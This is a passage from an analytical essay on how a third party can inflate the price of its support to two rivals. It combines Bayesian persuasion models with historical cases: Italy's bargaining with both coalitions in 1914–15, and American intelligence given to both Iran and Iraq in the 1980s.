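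Under the best rule for C, A never passes up help in a close contest, because C says "lopsided" only when that is true. But A gains nothing from the reports on average, since on hearing "close" it is indifferent between buying and not buying. This indifference also makes the rule fragile, because C sells nothing if A actually needs a belief of 0.65 to buy. C could leave a margin by reporting "close" in only 1/7 of lopsided contests, which raises A's belief to 0.75 and lowers sales to 40%. Robertson extends the prosecutor's example to a judge who loses more from a wrongful conviction than she gains from a correct verdict. The judge's loss aversion makes persuasion less effective, and one of the findings depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how strong it is.

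C gains from the rule because A's decision switches from no to yes when its belief reaches 0.6. If A's payment were instead proportional to its belief, no credible rule could raise the average payment, because A's beliefs after the reports must average to its initial belief. Here A's belief is 0.6 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to 0.3. If A paid 100 points multiplied by its belief, C would receive 30 on average under any credible rule.

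If a close contest means a lead of 0 and a lopsided one a lead of 2, A's ceiling price is 6.1 points plus 32.2 times the probability it assigns to a close contest. With an initial probability of 0.3, this price averages 15.8 points whatever rule C adopts. A has a threshold of 0.6 only if something, such as an existing treaty, fixes the fee at about 25 points. C then earns an average of 12.7 points under the rule. If C could set its own fee, it would earn more by revealing nothing and charging 15.8 points every time.

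C's costs can make telling the truth its most profitable policy. Suppose helping costs C 20 points and C can charge the full ceiling price. If it always reveals the truth, it sells in 30% of contests at 38.3, for an average profit of 5.5 points. Under the rule with the 2/7 share, it sells in half of them at 25.4 and earns 2.7. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that full disclosure is best for a sender whose payoff curves upward as the listener's belief rises, and no disclosure is best for one whose payoff curves downward. C therefore has much less to gain from exaggerating to a well-informed buyer than the sixfold price increase suggests.

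### Disclosure by contest organisers

Economists have applied the same method to organisers who want rivals to work hard. Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Information Disclosure in Contests*, study a contest in which everyone knows how much the first contestant values the prize, but only the second contestant knows his own valuation. The organiser wants to maximise total effort and commits to a rule for revealing information about the second contestant's valuation.

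The 2014 working version assumes that each contestant's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If the second contestant's hidden valuation can take only two values, the organiser does best to reveal it fully or not at all. Full disclosure is best if the first contestant's valuation is at least the square root of the product of the two possible values. Otherwise, silence is best. Suppose the hidden value is 4 or 9 with equal probability, so the threshold is 6. By the paper's formulas, if the first contestant values the prize at 3, total effort is 2.03 under silence and 1.98 under full disclosure. If he values it at 7, total effort is 3.22 under silence and 3.24 under full disclosure. These differences are tiny. The paper attributes the pattern to balance, since evenly matched contestants compete harder and a weak contestant is discouraged when he learns that his opponent is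 very keen.

With three or more possible values, partial disclosure can be best. In one of the paper's examples, the first contestant values the prize at 2.5 and the second values it at 1, 4 or 9 with equal probability. Under the best rule, the organiser sends one message when the second contestant's value is 1 and another when it is 4. When the value is 9, the organiser sends the first message about two thirds of the time and the second otherwise. Total effort is 1.447 under this rule, 1.432 under silence and 1.403 under full disclosure. If the first contestant is strong enough, full disclosure is again best. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) finds that in a broad class of persuasion problems the sender never needs a message that covers more than two possible states of the world.

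The best policy also varies with the kind of contest. In Sorokin and Matros's symmetric model, where both contestants have private information, partial disclosure is never needed. *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests* (Kuang, Zhao and Zheng, 2018) studies contests in which losers cannot recover their effort, and finds that the best public message depends on how closely the contestants' valuations are correlated. *Information Disclosure in Contests* (Chen, 2019) compares public messages with private messages to each contestant. *Confidence Management in Tournaments* (2020) reports that its main insights still hold when the manager cares about the winner's effort instead of the total.

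None of these organisers is a swing player selling its support. The rivals' total effort goes into competing, and a third party may receive none of it. In the lottery contest, for example, evenly matched rivals try hardest, but parity does not raise C's ceiling price. So a league may want a close match even where a swing player would gain nothing from one. The organisers' information is also about how much a contestant wants the prize, whereas C's claim is about how strong that contestant is.

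### What wears a false report down

A second supplier can protect A if it gains when A wrongly believes the rivals are unevenly matched. A's creditors might qualify if A will repay them out of whatever it keeps. But if C always says "close" and the creditors always say "lopsided", A learns nothing from either, so the creditors have to bring evidence A can examine. If two suppliers both profit from closeness, their agreement doesn't confirm that the rivals are close. B's word also adds little to C's, because B wants to look strong.

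Suppose C always says "close", and the creditors can prove it wrong in half of the lopsided contests. Of 100 claims, 65 then go unrefuted, including the 30 true ones. A's belief that the contest is close is 0.46, which is too low for it to buy. If the creditors can refute C in 5/7 of the lopsided contests, 50 claims go unrefuted, A's belief is 0.6, and C sells exactly as often as under the committed rule. If they can refute 90% of the false claims, C sells in 37 contests. C should therefore prefer a fairly good check to none, because it makes the unrefuted lies believable, but C would sell less under an excellent check than under a fairly good one.

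Fighting reveals strength in a way that boasts cannot. Countries may also learn about their opponents by negotiating, and Fey and Ramsay cite Slantchev (2003) among the studies of this. Battles could therefore correct a false report. Suppose, for example, that A puts the probability that the contest is close at 0.6, and that A wins each battle with probability 0.5 if it is close and 0.8 if it is lopsided. One victory lowers A's estimate to 0.48, a second to 0.37 and a third to 0.27, which is below A's estimate before C said anything.

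A may learn this after it has paid. C's help also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In the ceiling-price model, A wins with C's help 69% of the time when the rivals start even and 99% of the time when A starts with a lead of 2, so a victory would lower A's belief in a close contest only from 0.6 to 0.51. A might even conclude that it would have lost without C.

Reputation keeps C honest only if A or later customers would eventually discover a lie. The 2014 version of Zhang and Zhou's paper argues that organisers usually hold the same contests repeatedly, so concern for their reputation often makes them keep their commitments. Suppose an honest C would make a sale in 30% of future contests, always for the same fee, and that discovery of one lie would end all its sales. A lie gains C one fee now. If discovery is certain, honesty pays better only if C expects at least four more contests,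 or at least seven if the chance of discovery is one half. A sports league can easily expect that many, but a state that can sell its entry into a major war perhaps once in a generation cannot, so reputation would keep it honest only if the lie would also damage its other dealings.

### Where deception still works

The limits on persuasion assume a careful listener. Kamenica (2019), a review of this literature, notes that it focuses on decision makers who understand how the information is generated and respond rationally. A may fall short of this standard without being naive, by knowing that C exaggerates but underestimating how often. If A thinks that C says "close" in 1/7 of lopsided contests when C really says it in all of them, A will put the probability of a close contest at 0.75 when it hears the word, and will buy every time.

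C can benefit just as much when A does not know its motive. Suppose A thinks C may be either a disinterested observer who always tells the truth or an interested supplier who always says "close". If A puts the chance that C is disinterested at 5/7 or more, A's belief in a close contest rises to at least 0.6 when C says "close". An interested C can then sell in every contest, even though A has reasoned correctly from what it knows. C may therefore gain more by hiding its interest than by improving its evidence. Hiding it is difficult for a state that openly demands payment for an alliance, but much easier for an informant who seems to have nothing to sell.

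C benefits from being A's only source mainly when A has already made one of these mistakes. A can disregard C's unsupported claims if it understands C's motive, even when nobody else can observe B's army. But if A trusts C, it may not discover the error until the fighting starts.

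## Italy's price for entering the First World War, 1914–15

When the First World War began, Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, the Central Powers. Nine months later it agreed to join their enemies, the Entente of Britain, France and Russia. Both coalitions bargained for its support during those months, so the case shows how a third party's terms changed as the war went better or worse for each side.

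Italy wanted land, most of it Austrian. Its best-known claims were the Trentino, an Italian-speaking region in the Alps, and the port of Trieste. It also came to want the Istrian peninsula south of Trieste and much of Dalmatia, the mostly Slavic coast beyond it. Outside Austria, it wanted Valona, an Albanian port across the Adriatic from Italy's heel.

### The first offers

Article VII of the alliance treaty entitled Italy to compensation if Austria-Hungary gained ground in the Balkans. On 24 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, the Italian ambassador in Berlin outlined a deal in which Italy would fight beside its allies and receive part of Austria's Italian provinces as compensation for Austrian gains in Serbia or Montenegro. Vienna refused to give up any land. *Una difficile scelta* (Monzali, 2017) explains that Austrian leaders hoped for a regional war in which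 Italian troops would be useless, and that they did not want to lose their military advantage over Italy. The price effect predicts that a state expecting an easy win will place a low value on help, as Austrian leaders did with Italy's.

Italy declared itself neutral on 2 August. The French president had already suggested winning it over with Valona and a free hand in Albania. According to Marcuzzi (2015), in *Anglo-Italian Relations during the First World War*, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was soon ready to promise Valona, the Trentino and Trieste. So the Entente was prepared to offer Trieste before anyone knew how the war would go. Italy's foreign minister, Antonino di San Giuliano, rejected a proposal of Nice, Corsica, Tunisia and Albania. As *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, points out, all but Albania were French, and Italy could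 get them only after France's complete defeat.

Britain's entry into the war on 4 August narrowed Italy's choices. Italy depended on British supplies, and the British and French fleets could attack its long coast. Monzali considers fighting beside Germany and Austria-Hungary to have been military suicide, which left neutrality or joining the Entente. The Entente was bidding for an ally that would otherwise stay neutral, and Austria-Hungary was bidding to keep a neutral from becoming an enemy. In the ceiling-price model, either outcome is worth half of what a player free to join either side could demand from evenly matched rivals.

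### Vienna gives ground slowly

San Giuliano drafted terms for the Entente on 4 October that covered Trieste and Istria but not Dalmatia. He died twelve days later. His successor, Sidney Sonnino, paused those talks and approached Vienna first.

*Diplomatic Documents Submitted to the Italian Parliament* (1915), published by the Royal Italian Embassy in London and known as the Green Book, presents Italy's side of this bargaining. The Italian government submitted it to parliament on 20 May 1915, three days before declaring war on Austria-Hungary, and had a strong incentive to choose telegrams that made Italy look patient. Italy's parallel talks with the Entente were still secret.

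On 9 December Sonnino claimed compensation for the Austrian advance into Serbia. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Berchtold, replied that the occupation was only momentary, but had agreed to talks by 20 December. By then the Serbs had retaken Belgrade. In January Sonnino admitted that the Austrian withdrawal made compensation seem less urgent, but asked whether Vienna would discuss ceding its own territory. Because Article VII tied Italy's legal claim to Austrian success, the withdrawal weakened that claim while Austria-Hungary's need for Italian neutrality grew.

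Germany pressed Austria-Hungary to cede territory to Italy. The German special envoy in Rome, Prince Bülow, told Sonnino on 11 January that Berlin was sending a diplomat to Vienna to obtain the Trentino for Italy. Three days later he warned that Austria would rather fight than give up Trieste. At the end of the month, German officials considered compensating Austria-Hungary with a coal district in Russian Poland. But in February Berchtold's successor, Baron Burián, surprised the Italian ambassador with counter-demands based on Italy's own occupation of Valona and the Dodecanese islands in the Aegean.

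Vienna agreed in principle on 9 March to cede land, but it would not hand anything over until after the war. Italy insisted on immediate transfer. On 20 March Germany offered to guarantee the later handover, according to *Italy and Austria*, a May 1915 newspaper summary of the Green Book. On 27 March Vienna at last made a concrete proposal, offering Italy the Trentino but not Trieste.

Sonnino replied in April with a longer list. He asked for the Trentino with part of South Tyrol, the Isonzo valley, some Dalmatian islands and Valona, and for Trieste and northern Istria to become a free city. On 29 April, the Italian ambassador in Vienna reported Austria-Hungary's views on these demands, three days after Italy had signed with the Entente.

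### The Entente and Dalmatia

Sonnino asked London for much more. On 16 February he sent his ambassador there, Guglielmo Imperiali, a memorandum that claimed Dalmatia as far south as the river Narenta. Imperiali noted in his diary that nobody had mentioned Dalmatia in the November talks. On Sonnino's orders he withheld the memorandum at first, then gave it to Grey on 4 March. Italy also wanted the Entente to promise not to make a separate peace, to keep Austria-Hungary from turning its whole army on Italy, and to have the British and French fleets help destroy the Austrian one.

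Only Dalmatia caused serious trouble, because Russia wanted a wide outlet to the Adriatic for its client Serbia. Sonnino agreed on 27 March to give up the port of Spalato, now Split, but on 3 April he threatened to withdraw all his proposals if the Entente insisted on its amendments. The parties settled the wording on the Dalmatian islands on 14 April and then argued about when Italy would enter the war.

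The Treaty of London, signed on 26 April 1915, committed Italy to enter the war within a month. In return, the Entente promised it the Trentino and South Tyrol up to the Brenner Pass, Trieste, Istria, northern Dalmatia with many islands, Valona and the Dodecanese. It also promised Italy a share of any war indemnity and a British loan of £50 million. Marcuzzi cites estimates that the territories Italy claimed held about 650,000 Italians, 700,000 Slovenes and Croats and 230,000 German speakers.

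Trieste was the clearest difference between the two bids. The Entente had been ready to promise it since August, while Vienna still refused to cede it in April. A better Austrian offer might have changed Italy's decision. On 10 March, when Grey already had his demands, Sonnino wrote privately to Imperiali that he expected little from Vienna, but that no Italian government could refuse if Austria freely offered what Italy wanted.

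### Whether the price followed the war news

| Period | War news | Talks with Austria-Hungary | Talks with the Entente |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1914 | Germany invades Belgium and France | Vienna refuses to cede its own land | Entente ready to promise the Trentino, Trieste and Valona |
| September–October | France and Britain stop Germany at the Marne; Russia defeats Austria-Hungary in Galicia | No Austrian land on offer | Italian draft includes Istria |
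| December | Austria-Hungary takes Belgrade and loses it again | Vienna agrees to discuss compensation | Talks at a standstill |
| January–February 1915 | Austrian attacks in the Carpathians fail; Dardanelles bombardment begins on 19 February | Vienna makes counter-demands | Italy adds Dalmatia to its terms on 16 February |
| March | Naval attack on the Dardanelles fails on the 18th; Przemyśl surrenders on the 22nd | Vienna accepts cession on the 9th and offers the Trentino on the 27th | Italy presents its terms on the 4th and drops Spalato on the 27th |
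| April | Russian offensive in the Carpathians stalls; Allied troops land at Gallipoli on the 25th | Vienna rejects most Italian demands | Treaty signed on the 26th |

Austria-Hungary offered Italy more as its own army did worse. After months of German pressure, it agreed in principle to cede land two weeks before it lost Przemyśl, its great fortress in Galicia. It made a concrete offer of the Trentino five days after the fortress surrendered, while Russian troops were threatening to cross the Carpathians into Hungary. The surrender can therefore explain at most the timing of the concrete offer.

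Even if Austria's offers clearly rose with its defeats, that would not prove that they rose because the two sides were closely matched. A frightened state may offer more as it falls behind, whereas in the ceiling-price model its bid falls once it is far behind. The Austrian offers fit the model only if Vienna thought either side could still win the war as a whole. That was a reasonable view in March 1915, when German armies held most of Belgium and part of northern France.

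Italy's demands on the Entente also grew during the stalemate. 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Italy)* links the increase to Austrian defeats in the east, the fading hope of a short war, and Prime Minister Antonio Salandra's harder line from October. A longer war with a less certain outcome would make Italian help more valuable, as the theory predicts. But the Austrian defeats could have raised the demands simply by making Austrian land look easier to take.

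The Dardanelles operation, the Entente's attempt to force the straits leading to Constantinople, had less influence on the terms than its timing suggests. The bombardment began three days after the date of Sonnino's memorandum, so it cannot have prompted the claim to Dalmatia, though it may have hastened the memorandum's delivery to Grey. Some people in London worried that a defeat might deter Italy and wanted to postpone the attack until Italy had committed itself, but Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, resisted them.

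Their worry points to an effect that the ceiling-price model leaves out. The Entente was promising land it had yet to conquer, so its promises were worth more to Italy when the Entente seemed likely to win. If Italy lowered its estimate of the Entente's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, the Entente would have to promise 50% more land to make an equally attractive offer. Its bids could therefore rise after a defeat even if Italian help had become no more useful. *Britain and Italian Intervention, 1914–1915* (1969) quotes Grey's complaint that diplomacy suited to a time of Allied success was "hopelessly unsuitable" when the Germans seemed to be winning.

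Sonnino worried about missing the right moment, and said in December that Italy must enter as late as possible, but not too late. At the end of March and in early April, Italian embassies reported rumours that Russia might make a separate peace with Austria-Hungary or Germany. According to the newspaper summary of the Green Book, the Italian government thought the rumours about Austria had some foundation and pressed Vienna for an early reply. Such a peace would have freed Austrian troops to face Italy and given Vienna much less reason to make concessions. This is the nearest evidence that Italy feared its help would become worthless, and it concerns a negotiated peace, not a quick victory. Italian leaders were also afraid of joining the losing side, so they needed the war's outcome to be uncertain enough for Italy's entry to matter but clear enough for entry to be safe.

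The Entente's position worsened soon after the signing, when German and Austrian armies attacked at Gorlice on 2 May and began to drive the Russians out of Galicia. The Entente might have offered more for Italian help then, but Italy entered the war on 23 May on the terms it had already accepted.

### What Italy tried to make the rivals believe

Sonnino tried hard to shape what the other governments believed Italy would do. In messages to Vienna and Berlin, he described unrest in parliament, a growing movement for war, and a monarchy whose strength came from national feeling. On 1 February he warned through Bülow that further delay would mean higher demands. He made a similar threat to the Entente in April.

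Neither these telegrams nor the accounts by Marcuzzi and Monzali show any sign that Italy tried to make either coalition think the war was closer than it was. It tried to influence only their view of its intentions, which is a different way to inflate leverage. Italy would have gained little from lying about the balance. The coalitions were fighting each other every day and knew more about the front than a neutral did. The war was also close enough in the winter of 1914–15 that exaggeration would have added little to what Italy could demand.

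It is harder to judge how much Sonnino was bluffing. The British ambassador in Rome, Sir Rennell Rodd, wrote on 2 April that he did not think Sonnino was "merely bargaining to get the most he can". But Salandra told a colleague that month that Italy should ask for a lot so it would have something to give up at a future peace congress. Some of the demands were therefore larger than Italy needed, even if the threat to stay out was real.

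### Other reasons for the price

In the ceiling-price model, both rivals would give the same amount for Italy's support. The actual offers were far apart, mainly because the two sides were offering different land. Austria-Hungary had to give up its own territory. Burián told the Italian ambassador that these lands were regarded as hereditary possessions, and that ceding them might set a precedent in an empire of many nationalities. He also needed the consent of both the Austrian and Hungarian governments. Bülow reported another fear in Vienna, that one concession would only lead to further demands.

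Austria-Hungary would have preferred to offer Italy another country's land instead of its own. Sonnino ruled this out on 23 January, arguing that a neutral country could accept territory from the belligerent that owned it, but would be taking sides if it accepted territory that belonged to that belligerent's enemy. The Entente could offer Italy enemy territory because it wanted Italy to take sides.

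Monzali observes that the Entente powers had no difficulty giving away other people's land, but they were much less generous when their own interests were at stake. Russia resisted Italy's claims to Dalmatia for Serbia's sake, and Grey seemed irritated when Imperiali raised colonial claims on 25 March. The treaty promised Italy only "equitable compensation" if Britain and France took German colonies in Africa.

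Domestic politics also led Italy's government to demand more. Most Italians opposed the war, and the former prime minister Giovanni Giolitti, who led the largest group in parliament, wrote in a letter published on 2 February that Italy could gain a good deal without fighting. Salandra hoped that a successful war would break Giolitti's hold on politics and strengthen the right. Whether he chose neutrality or war, he needed gains large enough to justify the decision at home. He and Sonnino also remembered 1866, when Italy went to war under a treaty that promised too little, and did not obtain South Tyrol or Istria.

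Marcuzzi thinks none of this would have been enough to bring Italy into the war if Italy had not depended on Britain. If he is right, Italy had fewer alternatives than its demands implied, and the Entente may have conceded more than it had to.

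## American intelligence for both Iran and Iraq, 1984–87

In the mid-1980s the United States secretly gave intelligence to both Iran and Iraq while professing neutrality in their war, which began with Iraq's invasion in September 1980 and ended in 1988. Italy had little to tell the two coalitions about the front that they did not already know, but American satellites photographed places that neither the Iranian nor the Iraqi army could see. The American case is the closest historical match for a third party that informs both rivals, and Iran and Iraq each later accused the United States of lying.

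The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) dealt with Iraq, while a few members of the president's National Security Council (NSC) staff dealt with Iran as part of a secret arms deal. The CIA's director, William Casey, knew about both operations.

### What Iraq received

In 1984, when some people feared that Iran would overrun Iraq, President Reagan signed a directive allowing the CIA to share limited intelligence with Baghdad to prevent a total Iraqi collapse, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to Be Director of Central Intelligence* (1991). Gates had been responsible for preparing the intelligence.

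*CIA Aiding Iraq in Gulf War* (Woodward, 1986) revealed the arrangement to the public. Woodward's sources said that Iraq received some help in 1984 and regular satellite information from early 1985. In August 1986 the CIA set up a direct link to Baghdad through a special unit in the American embassy. Iraq, which was bombing Iran's oil terminals, pumping stations and power plants, could now learn within hours what a raid had destroyed and plan the next one. Soon after the link opened, Iraqi aircraft made a surprise attack on the oil terminal at Sirri Island, which Iran had supposedly thought was safe.

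Officials disagreed about what Iraq was getting. Two of Woodward's sources said that it received parts of the photographs. In *Source says U.S. sends data to Iraq* (Johnson, 1986), a senior official said that it received only assessments of bomb damage. According to the Senate committee, the NSC widened the CIA's authority in April 1986 to cover the results of Iraqi operations, and again in October to help Iraq pursue the war. CIA officers may have exceeded their authority twice during the summer between those changes.

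The starting date is also in dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Gave Data to Iraq 3 Months Before Invasion* cites two congressional sources for December 1984, but also a New York Times report that the sharing began in the spring of 1982, well before Reagan's directive. The dates may differ partly because occasional briefings could count as the start, or only a regular supply. PRI (2013), drawing on declassified CIA files, describes a decision to give Iraq critical intelligence towards the end of 1987, when Iran again seemed close to a decisive victory. That must have been a later stage of the same help.

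### What Iran received

Officially, the United States was trying to stop other countries from arming Iran. But in August and September 1985 Israel sent Iran 504 American-made TOW antitank missiles, which Washington later agreed to replace, and in January 1986 Reagan authorised direct American sales. Groups with ties to Iran were holding Americans in Lebanon, and the Tower Commission (1987), which investigated the affair for Reagan, saw an apparent link between the arms deals and efforts to free the hostages.

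Intelligence soon became part of the bargain. The fullest account is the U.S. Congress' *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988). On 24 January Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, who ran the operation from the NSC staff, drew up a schedule for trading missiles and intelligence for the hostages. The Iranians had asked for a map of Iraqi positions along the border. Casey's deputy, John McMahon, objected in a cable that a map showing Iraqi units, unlike defensive missiles, would help Iran to attack, with possibly "cataclysmic results" for Iraq. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, did not dispute this. He thought the most the United States could lose was 1,000 missiles and a map that would soon be out of date, and the CIA supplied the intelligence.

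Iran received more that autumn through a new group of contacts called the second channel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Aided Iraq in War With Iran, Book Says*, the journalist Robin Wright found that this material covered Iraq's defensive positions and troop strengths. She credits it with part of Iran's success in early 1987, when an offensive drove six miles into Iraq and reached the outer defences of Basra, the country's second-largest city. In her account, the intelligence helped determine where Iran sent its troops and artillery, and how many, but did not change its strategy. If she is right, the material was accurate enough to help an attacker, and McMahon's fear was justified.

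| Period | Intelligence for Iraq | Dealings with Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Reagan authorises limited sharing | Washington tries to block arms sales by other countries |
| 1985 | Regular satellite-derived data from early in the year | Israel delivers 504 TOW missiles in August and September |
| January–February 1986 | An American forecast misses the Iranian attack on Faw | Washington sells 1,000 TOWs and agrees to provide intelligence on Iraqi positions |
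| April–May 1986 | NSC approves intelligence on the results of Iraqi operations | American envoys describe a Soviet threat in Tehran |
| August 1986 | Direct Washington–Baghdad link opens | NSC staff prepare to move to the second channel |
| October 1986 | NSC approves more help for Iraq's war effort | North meets Iranians in Frankfurt and Mainz |

### A war without a winner

American officials said they wanted the war to end with no winners and no losers. One told Johnson that a victory for either side was in no country's interest, and that the aim was to end the war quickly, not to prolong it. Another official told Woodward that the combination of arms for Iran and intelligence for Iraq was "a cynical attempt to engineer a stalemate", which the administration denied.

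The critic and the administration's defenders agreed that Washington wanted to prevent a victory, but disagreed about whether it wanted the fighting to continue. If it did, it would resemble the third party in Szydlowski's model, which gains as long as two players stay in the contest. Washington's help to both sides doesn't show which view is right, because a government trying to force a compromise might also help both.

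It is also hard to find one plan behind what Americans told the two governments in October 1986. In the US Government's transcripts, *Meetings between US and Iranian Representatives in Frankfurt and Mainz, West Germany* (1986), North told the Iranians that any large arms supply had to be part of efforts towards "a military balance in the region" and an honourable end to the war. He later reminded them that Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser who had led the May mission to Tehran, had said the United States did not want them to lose. He also let his interpreter pass on an obscenity about Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, as Reagan's own opinion.

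In the same month, according to Woodward, Casey met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, to make sure that Iraq was happy with the American intelligence it was receiving and to encourage more attacks on economic targets in Iran. Each government was therefore receiving encouragement in private, which is more likely than a public statement to make both sides optimistic. But North and Casey were offering sympathy and support, and neither is on record as telling his listeners that they were about to win.

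In January 1986 North drafted a memo for Reagan about an Israeli plan for the arms sales, and it contained a doubtful claim about the balance of the war. According to the U.S. Congress report, North wrote that Israel was very concerned about Iran's deteriorating position and thought it essential to preserve a balance of power. McMahon and the secretaries of state and defence all later testified that this picture contradicted American intelligence estimates. The United States, the third party here, was itself receiving reports from an interested supplier. Charles Allen, a CIA official involved in the operation, wrote in April that the Israelis were "anxious" to supply arms to Iran because they wanted it to prevail. They may have sincerely believed that Iran was losing, but the claim also made the sales look like a way to restore the balance, which suited both Israel and North.

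### The claim that both sides received false data

In January 1987 the New York Times reported that the United States had deliberately given Iran and Iraq distorted intelligence to keep either from winning. *Soviet Threat Toward Iran Overstated, Casey Concluded* (Woodward and Morgan, 1987) collected the official responses. A CIA spokesman called the article false and said it would be "stupid" to give either side false information. Secretary of State George Shultz said that, as far as he knew, everything given to Iraq had been accurate, but he did not mention Iran.

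A congressional source said the intelligence given to Iran had been generally accurate except once, when the Americans overstated the strength of Iraqi forces so that Iran would not attack. This is the best evidence of a false report about the balance between the two rivals. It comes from one anonymous person who gave no date and did not identify the forces involved, but who was otherwise defending the intelligence and had no obvious reason to invent an exception.

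This lie overstated Iraq's strength, which made the war look closer if Iran was ahead but made Iran's position look more hopeless if Iraq was. American estimates gave Iraq at least four times as much major equipment as Iran, and about a million regular ground troops to Iran's 250,000. Yet Iran had three times the population, and an analyst quoted by Johnson said experts thought the war had been tilting slightly in Iran's favour. In either case, a private message like this would make Iran less confident and less inclined to attack, which was apparently its purpose.

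Discouraging both armies would have lowered the price a supplier could charge for its help. Rivals will pay the most when they believe they are evenly matched, so two equal rivals will pay less if the supplier tells each one that its enemy is ahead. A supplier that wants to prevent attacks will therefore often tell different lies from one that wants a fee, and even if the New York Times was right about the deception, that would not show that Washington was trying to make its help more valuable.

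Iraq also accused Washington of misleading it about Iranian intentions. Stars and Stripes' *Iraq says U.S. gave misleading data* (1987) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Taha Yassin Ramadan told the Wall Street Journal that the United States had done so because it wanted Iraq to lose. Iraq's suspicions dated from February 1986, when Iran launched a major assault in the far south and captured Faw, after the Americans had insisted that it would strike the centre of the border.

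This is weak evidence of deception. Armies try to hide where they will attack, so American analysts could have made an honest mistake. Ramadan was also speaking two months after Iraq learned of the arms sales, which gave his government a reason to reinterpret an old failure as betrayal and an excuse for a defeat. But the United States decided to give Iran intelligence on Iraqi positions in the same month that Iran attacked Faw, so Iraq was right that its supplier was also helping its enemy, even if the forecast was an honest mistake.

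The Senate committee's account of the sharing with Iraq does not mention false data. The omission is only weak evidence, because the committee was mainly asking whether the CIA should have told Congress about the arrangement. But its answer has some bearing on the dispute. Bobby Inman, a retired admiral, testified that the test was whether the United States was helping Iraq do what it already intended to do or trying to make it do something else. The nominee, Robert Gates, said the aim was to improve Iraq's ability to fight, not to influence its behaviour. A majority of the committee accepted that the sharing was not a covert action. It would be hard to reach that conclusion while knowing of a programme to change Iraq's decisions with false reports.

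There is therefore some evidence of one false report to Iran, and not much evidence of a general policy of deceiving both sides.

### The Soviet threat to Iran

The evidence of deliberate deception is much better for a different danger, a Soviet attack on Iran. In early April 1986 North wrote a memo about the coming mission to Tehran. He said the Americans had convinced the Iranians that the Soviet Union posed a serious threat, both soon and in the longer term, and had real and deceptive intelligence to demonstrate it during the visit. He wrote that stressing the threat had helped bring the Iranians to agreement about the hostages and had increased their desire for the means to deter the Soviets. The National Security Archive at George Washington University has a copy of the memo.

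This comes close to what the theory predicts. A supplier exaggerates a danger, and its customer wants more of what it sells. The sellers also stood to make a large profit. Under the plan in North's memo, Iran would pay $17 million for spare parts for HAWK antiaircraft missiles, and the CIA would receive only $3.65 million to buy them. The memo set aside $12 million for the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the White House supported. The congressional investigators concluded that this use of the money gave the Americans an incentive to charge Iran as much as it would pay.

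Some evidence supports North's claim that the warnings increased demand. In early March the Iranians had told the Americans that they needed no more TOWs. A month later, North expected them to ask for 3,000 as a deterrent to a Soviet attack. But North's information came from Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian middleman whom the CIA considered a fabricator. The examiner who gave Ghorbanifar a lie-detector test that January judged that he had lied on 13 of 15 questions. Ghorbanifar would profit from a sale, so he had his own reason to report that Iran was eager to buy. Iran was also at war and needed weapons whatever the Soviets intended.

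Some of the Americans probably believed in the threat themselves. In May 1985 Graham Fuller, the CIA's senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, warned that the Iranian government was faltering and that the Soviet Union was well placed to gain influence. He suggested letting Western countries sell arms to Iran. Critics later alleged that Gates had pressed Fuller to ignore the agency's Soviet specialists. Fuller denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Official Says CIA Fabricated Some Iran Data*, but Gates admitted persuading the State Department to drop a dissenting footnote.

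By the time North wrote his memo, the official view had changed or was about to. Fuller told Gordon (1987), in *White House Knew of a Shift on Iran, C.I.A. Officials Say*, that within four or five months he had concluded that the trends he saw in May 1985 were not continuing. He told officials across the government, though not in a widely distributed paper. In the spring of 1986 Casey issued a formal estimate that rated the danger lower. An official who had read it summarised it for Woodward and Morgan as "the Russians are not coming to Iran". The estimate relied partly on information from the Iranians involved in the arms deal, so the Americans were warning Iran about a threat that their Iranian contacts had helped them discount.

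Casey's estimate reached the White House before McFarlane's delegation flew to Tehran on 25 May. The next day an NSC official there described Soviet forces around Iran and the threat they posed. The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Warned Iran of Invasion* reported a March 1987 sermon by Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of Iran's parliament. He said the envoys had claimed that 36 Soviet divisions were massed near the Caspian Sea, ready to invade, and had shown a satellite photograph marked with the divisions' planned routes. He thought the Americans wanted to draw Iran into a war with the Soviet Union and away from the one with Iraq.

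Once the visit was public, Rafsanjani had a political reason to appear unconvinced, and his account does not establish which part of the briefing was false. Gates had helped assemble real intelligence for it, and a correct count of divisions could have supported a false claim about what those divisions would do. North's memo shows that he was ready to deceive, but no one has identified a specific item in the briefing as deceptive.

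Even if the whole briefing was misleading, it was about whether the Soviet Union would attack Iran, not how evenly matched Iran and Iraq were. The Americans made a Soviet attack seem more likely, which can also increase demand for arms, but they were not trying to make Iran look like a match for the far stronger Soviet Union.

### What Iran and Iraq could check

After years of buying arms abroad, Iranian officials knew roughly what weapons should cost, and one of them had a microfiche listing the prices of individual HAWK parts. In the summer of 1986 Ghorbanifar complained that he had been charged $15 million for arms that had cost the CIA no more than $6.7 million. He later forwarded the microfiche, which proved to be genuine, to the Americans. North told George Cave, a retired CIA officer working on the operation, to defend the prices as legitimate, and later proposed making a false price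 list.

Iran could also inspect the weapons it bought, and it rejected 18 HAWK missiles within days of their arrival in November 1985. Reports about Iraqi troops were harder to check, but scouts and prisoners could help Iran's front-line commanders roughly judge their accuracy, and an attack would quickly reveal a large error. An exaggerated report meant to prevent an attack was less likely to be discovered, because if it worked, Iran would never test the Iraqi line. The Soviet threat was the hardest to judge. Iran might confirm that the Soviet divisions existed, but months without an invasion would not prove that none had been planned.

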